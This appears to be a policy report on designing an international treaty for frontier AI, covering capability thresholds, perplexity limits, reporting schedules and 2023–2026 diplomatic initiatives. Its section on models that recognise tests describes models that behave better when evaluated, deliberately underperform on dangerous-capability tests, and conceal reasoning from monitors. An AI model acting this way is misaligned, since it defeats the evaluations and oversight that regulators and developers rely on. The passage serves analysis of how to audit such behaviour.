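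A capability threshold avoids this problem, because a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether it cost a million dollars or a billion. But it is hard to agree on what counts as proof. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a test can significantly change a model's score. They also describe Luca Righetti's suggestion to start with the result that would persuade policymakers to act and design the test around it. One example is a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. States could write such a test into the treaty, which would leave less to argue about later. But a trial with human volunteers could take months, and it could start only after the model had been trained.

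#### The perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity as a common measure. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

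On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The Next Web reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal is addressed to companies, so a treaty could use it only if states imposed the limits by law.

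A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on computation. If a new method lets Northlight reach a score of 0.70 with a tenth of the chips, a perplexity limit of 0.70 still applies. Northlight would also see the score approaching the limit during training, before the model had any users.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

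| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure. For example, a company might leave some kinds of text out of pretraining to keep its score above the limit, then teach the model the same material later. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Anthropic's further point that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

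Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning and that companies use different test data. Companies can compare scores if they cooperate. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, but thezvi explains that this was directly comparable only because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test set and splits text into tokens in the same way. Chinese developers have no reason or opportunity to use OpenAI's private code. A treaty body would need its own secret collection of text, replaced often enough that no developer could train on it, and a unit of measurement that doesn't depend on tokens, such as bits per byte.

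Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks run after all training is complete with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This is the better approach for a treaty, because if a developer games one measure, another may reveal it. Perplexity could still be one of the measures, and Pachocki's proposal already refers to "other measurements". Drafters should list all the measures in the treaty from the beginning, even with provisional values, because adding one later may be slow. Parties to the ozone treaty could lower a limit on a listed gas within a year, but needed a new ratification to control an unlisted one.

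### Models that recognise tests

A national report may soon include evaluation results, such as a finding that a model tried to deceive its testers in 1 percent of trials. Such a figure is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. OpenAI expects models to become still more aware that they are being tested or trained. It also expects the main methods for auditing whether models' goals match their developers' intentions to decline further.

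Suppose a Northlight model breaks its instructions in 5 percent of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1 percent. If its successor recognises 95 percent of tests and still breaks its instructions in 5 percent of real tasks, they will measure 0.25 percent. Arden would honestly report a fourfold improvement, even though the model's behaviour in real tasks had not changed.

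In Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models may really be better behaved, but Kaplan cautions that they are also more aware of being evaluated, and the score alone cannot separate the two explanations.

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could deliberately do badly on it. Reading the model's written reasoning is at best a partial check. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and says Claude Mythos 5.1 can control the content of its written reasoning better than earlier models could. He still thinks monitors can track specific misconduct, such as escaping a closed test environment, if developers improve the monitors along with the models.

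A treaty could require developers to report how often a model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and its results when it did not. It could also require figures from monitoring real use, which are harder for a model to anticipate. Reviewers should give more weight to a fall in incidents during ordinary use than to a fall in a misalignment score, provided the developer's monitoring has not become worse.

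### Annual reports and new models

Yearly reports suit laws and budgets, which change slowly. Suppose Arden reports each March on the previous calendar year, and the committee reviews the report in October. A model that Northlight finishes in January 2027 would first appear in the March 2028 report, and the committee would discuss it 21 months after Northlight finished it. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated OpenAI's March 2026 model from GPT-6.2. At that pace, Northlight would have built three or four newer generations by then.

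Thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4 nearly three years earlier, and that scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A committee reviewing a report on 2025 in October 2026 could have missed this improvement, because the report would have described a long plateau just as OpenAI was finishing the models that ended it.

Events would be a better trigger for reports than the calendar. According to UA.News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that American law require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before release. A treaty could require a short notice to the secretariat at the same three points, or whenever a model passed a set score, and keep the annual report for the state's laws and enforcement. The secretariat could also monitor whether AI progress is speeding up. In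 simulations, Epoch AI's benchmark method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. That would be soon enough to call an emergency meeting, though real data would be messier.

### Consent to rules that keep changing

Quick amendment gives people less say over the rules that bind them. If Arden's parliament ratifies a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a foreign committee lowers it to 10^24, smaller Arden companies will have duties that no elected member voted for. Corvia has few experts and may not be able to judge a technical proposal in 45 days, so its silence would be weak evidence that it agrees.

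In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not law that US courts could enforce. The court was concerned about giving lawmaking power to an international body. Faster phase-outs had a stronger legal basis, because Congress had instructed the Environmental Protection Agency in advance to speed up its own schedule whenever the parties tightened theirs. An AI treaty would need a similar statute in each host state, or its fast amendments might bind the government but not companies.

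Opt-outs let states avoid being bound by amendments they reject, but the states most likely to opt out are the ones the amendments are meant to regulate. If an AI treaty copied the SOLAS amendment procedure but counted computing capacity instead of tonnage, the United States, with 72 percent of that capacity, could block any amendment alone. If the treaty removed this blocking power but kept the opt-out, the United States could let an amendment lowering a threshold pass and then opt out of it.

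Parliaments can keep more control by limiting what they delegate. They might let an expert body move the threshold only between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and only for duties to report and test. A duty to stop training would still need a protocol. An urgent change could expire after six months unless the conference confirmed it. Finke's conditions for relaxing a cap could go through the same procedure. Host states would find these terms easier to accept than an open-ended power.

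A fixed compute threshold also fails to preserve what a parliament agreed to. If *g* is 6, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when Arden ratified the treaty would need less than 2 × 10^25 a year later, and the treaty would no longer cover new models with the capability that led Arden's parliament to vote for it.

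## What governments have agreed to and refused since 2023

Governments have not yet opened negotiations on a frontier AI treaty. Since 2023 they have mostly issued declarations and founded forums. The texts they have agreed on give some idea of what states might accept, though the wording is often weaker than the headlines suggest.

### The summits of 2023 to 2025

The United States and China both joined the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Logic reported that nearly 30 governments agreed there to set up a scientific network to follow advances in AI. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the two countries held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 but reached no decisions and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions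 to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the overall results as modest.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis moved from AI safety to AI adoption, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains. China, India and 56 other countries signed a statement supporting open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). That September, the UN launched a new forum on AI governance. The United States had opposed the idea in the Security Council the day before, CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports.

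### July 2026: a UN forum and a Shanghai treaty

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created both the forum and a scientific panel of 40 experts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, called the panel an "early warning system". Neither body can make rules or require states to report. Shortly before the Dialogue, the panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

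The Dialogue's clearest achievement was attendance. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in discussions on the subject before, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. But many governments were less interested in limiting frontier models than in getting access to AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that in the consultations for the Dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The initiatives Guterres announced in Geneva dealt with child safety, capacity building, funding and environmental transparency, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

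Some officials in Geneva that week doubted that a treaty was possible. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Lamanauskas knows the UN well, but the ITU writes technical standards, the main alternative to a treaty. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, in 2027.

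On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) names China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African countries. Experts at a Brookings meeting described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. Neither Stan nor Brookings mentions a duty to report on models, verification or thresholds of any kind.

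Villalobos and Maas predicted that China might coordinate a rival treaty for countries that felt excluded, and WAICO partly confirms this. It has roughly the membership they expected and no Western members, but there is no sign yet of the strict risk controls they also expected.

### The September call and Singapore's speech

The most relevant text for a frontier AI treaty is the one that Finland and Norway led in September. In President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission make three requests:

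- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

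No other declaration of 2026 names both verification and capability thresholds. However, the leaders do not say what inspectors would verify or where the thresholds would be, and they do not mention a treaty. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a pause. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the declaration as a call for "binding" oversight, but the declaration does not use that word.

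The first signatories included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Five days after the call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states must explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Of the governments covered here, Singapore has come closest to endorsing a framework convention, but his statement stops short of the proposal in Garekar's headline. Balakrishnan wanted testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He suggested the ITU and the IAEA as models for an institution. He also said it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers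 and the money at stake. His convention would therefore probably look more like the CIGI proposal than the superintelligence treaties. Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan separately called for a common international legal framework.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first six states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

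ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contents. Signatories will create a common framework for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promise better early warnings and notification of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a special mechanism for this. Developers are to build in ways to shut down their models and let qualified independent experts evaluate them. Governments are to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

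If signatories kept these promises, reviewers would have much better material than the answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, because they could compare results across models. But the Call is not binding. It has no deadlines or sanctions, and it gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown, according to Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the Call contained what was needed but would never work without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

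Two weeks later, Macron said in a video message that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the Call's principles, and that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

### A UN framework within a year

Macron's message was for a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that Guterres asked states there to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. By the end of the day, according to dpa-AFX, he was asking them to "begin discussions" on such a framework.

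The framework would include coordinated testing, minimum transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that it would be a structure countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Guterres also said that it should not assume a one-size-fits-all model, WAM reported.

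National systems need the help. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A state without such a team might be unable to report an AI incident even if a treaty required it. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

| 2026 initiative | Who joined | Binding? | Reporting | Verification | Thresholds |
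|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | No | No duty | None | None |
| WAICO | 29 states | Founded by treaty | No known duty | None known | None known |
| September call | 32 states and the European Commission | No | Shared reports of serious incidents | An institution to "enable" it | Meetings when models cross them |
| Singapore's speech | One state, with a similar call from Türkiye | No | Not specified | IAEA as one model | Limits on autonomous systems, not defined |
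| US-China agreement | Two states | No | A channel for incidents | None announced | None announced |
| Paris Call | 18 leaders and 11 companies | No | Incident alerts and a public repository | Independent evaluations | None announced |
| Guterres's framework | Not yet negotiated | Not intended to be | Minimum transparency | Independent oversight | None announced |

### The positions of the main powers

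#### The United States

President Trump has opposed measures that might slow American companies. After meeting President Xi in September, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China because the United States was leading (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

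These statements can be reconciled because the voluntary White House Accord is a guardrail of the kind Trump accepts, while a treaty body with power over American companies would be robust regulation.

The administration does sign international texts that promote growth. In June the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In September, G20 ministers, including China's, agreed on a pro-innovation statement, according to Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). American officials also still attend safety meetings. The Treasury secretary took part in Macron's meeting in November, and Gill expected a senior diplomat to attend the one in Bridgetown.

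#### China

China presents itself as a partner for countries that want to build their own AI. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* argues that Beijing emphasises national sovereignty and works through the UN to gain influence over AI rules. China is also active in technical standards. Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads a new ITU project on evaluating AI models.

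Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China shared this position. Xi, however, said both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). That statement is a principle, not an offer to accept inspections. Experts at the Brookings meeting disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence.

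The summit produced one agreement on safety, under which the United States and China will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and continue a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. The White House's version, in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), except that the Americans write "super intelligence" for AI. Neither version defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing, but neither version would require it to.

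#### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in accepting legal duties, through its AI Act and its ratification of the Council of Europe convention. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed the September call. But the EU depends on American models. The G7 summit in June took place days after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The National (2026) reported that von der Leyen argued there that letting Europeans use the best models safely was in both sides' interest. The EU joined Pax Silica the same month.

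#### Middle powers and developing countries

Middle powers have influence and technical skill but no leading developer. They broadly agree on testing and incident reporting but differ on how to achieve them. Britain wants to raise AI during its 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports closer technical cooperation but stresses that states may monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The leaders of both countries took part in Macron's meeting, but neither country was among the six first signatories listed by the Canadian government.

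Others want to depend less on foreign models. In a note, Yoshua Bengio and others warned countries without frontier models that they would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", and proposed that they develop advanced AI together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes the plan.

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the UN's 2024 digital compact. She told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries asked at the time whether "safety" was a way to deny them the technology, much as they thought the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was. Dwan now sees more agreement that safety needs discussion. In Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, supported holding a developer accountable if its agent hacked a bank in her country. She also agreed that governments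 should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency.

### What signatures can predict

Signatures on a declaration mostly show which topics a government is willing to discuss. On this evidence, incident reporting is the best candidate for a first agreement. It appears in the September call, the Paris Call and the US-China agreement, so both main host states have accepted some version of it. Verification is named only in the September call, which neither state signed at its launch.

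More specific texts also seem to attract fewer countries. The general Paris statement of 2025 was backed by 58 countries, while the September call has 32 and the Paris Call has 18. But the organisers were different, and the Paris Call had been open for only two weeks at the last count, during which its number of states had tripled.

Refusing to sign a non-binding text should be a stronger signal than signing one, because a government that will not endorse a principle is unlikely to accept a duty based on it. But a refusal can mislead when the government objects that the text is too weak. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 partly for this reason, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

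Declarations are even less reliable over several years. The United States joined the Bletchley declaration in 2023, signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and opposed the UN's efforts in 2025, after a change of president. A treaty that took six years to negotiate and ratify would have to survive at least one American presidential election. Trump's current opposition also does not show what his successor would do.

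Actions that require a government to give something up would be better evidence. For example, a government could pass a law requiring its developers to report to a foreign body, or give another country's testers access to an unreleased model. None of the 2026 declarations requires either.

### Four routes to a treaty

#### A convention open to all UN members

The best argument for starting at the UN is that a majority of states can open negotiations there without any host state's consent. A treaty would also need the countries that use foreign models, and the Geneva Dialogue showed that they will attend.

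But a majority can adopt a treaty that the important states ignore, as happened with the nuclear weapons ban. If negotiators required consensus instead, the United States could block the text. Experts at the Brookings meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

#### An agreement among a few states

The industry's concentration favours a small negotiation among the states that host developers, data centres and chip factories. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argues that a narrower focus on security risks may be more practical than broad summits, with other states helping to bridge the gap between the major powers. Seven nuclear exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, set a precedent when they began meeting privately in 1975 and then agreed on common export guidelines.

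Those guidelines restricted what exporters sold to others. A frontier AI agreement would also have to restrict what its members build themselves, which is much harder to accept. It would revive the suspicion Dwan describes, too, since a few rich states would be deciding who gets the technology. Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories within about six months, shows that the United States can assemble such a group quickly, but it covers supply chains, not limits on models.

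#### The United States and China first

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a cap on training would do little unless both joined. The Cold War offers a hopeful example of rivals agreeing on a treaty because they feared the same thing more than they feared each other. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the finished treaty opened for signature less than a year later.

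Washington and Beijing have probably not reached that point. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let both superpowers keep their weapons, whereas a cap on frontier AI would restrict the two countries that wrote it. Trump believes that the United States is at least a year ahead and that a slowdown would let others catch up. The relationship is also fragile. At the September summit, the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. A deal between them might also leave out what other countries want, such as compensation for victims or a share of the benefits.

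#### Middle powers first

A group such as the signatories of the September call could start without waiting for either host state. Its members could define a serious incident, agree on a reporting form and require foreign developers to use it as a condition of sale, as Macron's proposal would allow. In the invented example, Corvia and its neighbours could let Northlight sell to their hospitals only if it reports break-ins by its agents directly to them. Northlight might comply even if Arden never joined, because one form for 30 countries is less work than 30 different ones.

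The objection is that these countries need the models more than they may like to admit. In June, the US government showed that it could cut off foreign users at short notice, and several members of Pax Silica want reassurance that they will keep their access. A condition of sale would also not apply to a model that Northlight used only internally.

This route still looks like the best place to begin on incident reporting, because the states involved and some leading developers have already endorsed it. It could not produce a cap on training, which would need the United States and China. The middle powers could make it easier for those two to join later by defining an incident in a way that Washington and Beijing could also adopt for their own channel, which has no public definition yet.
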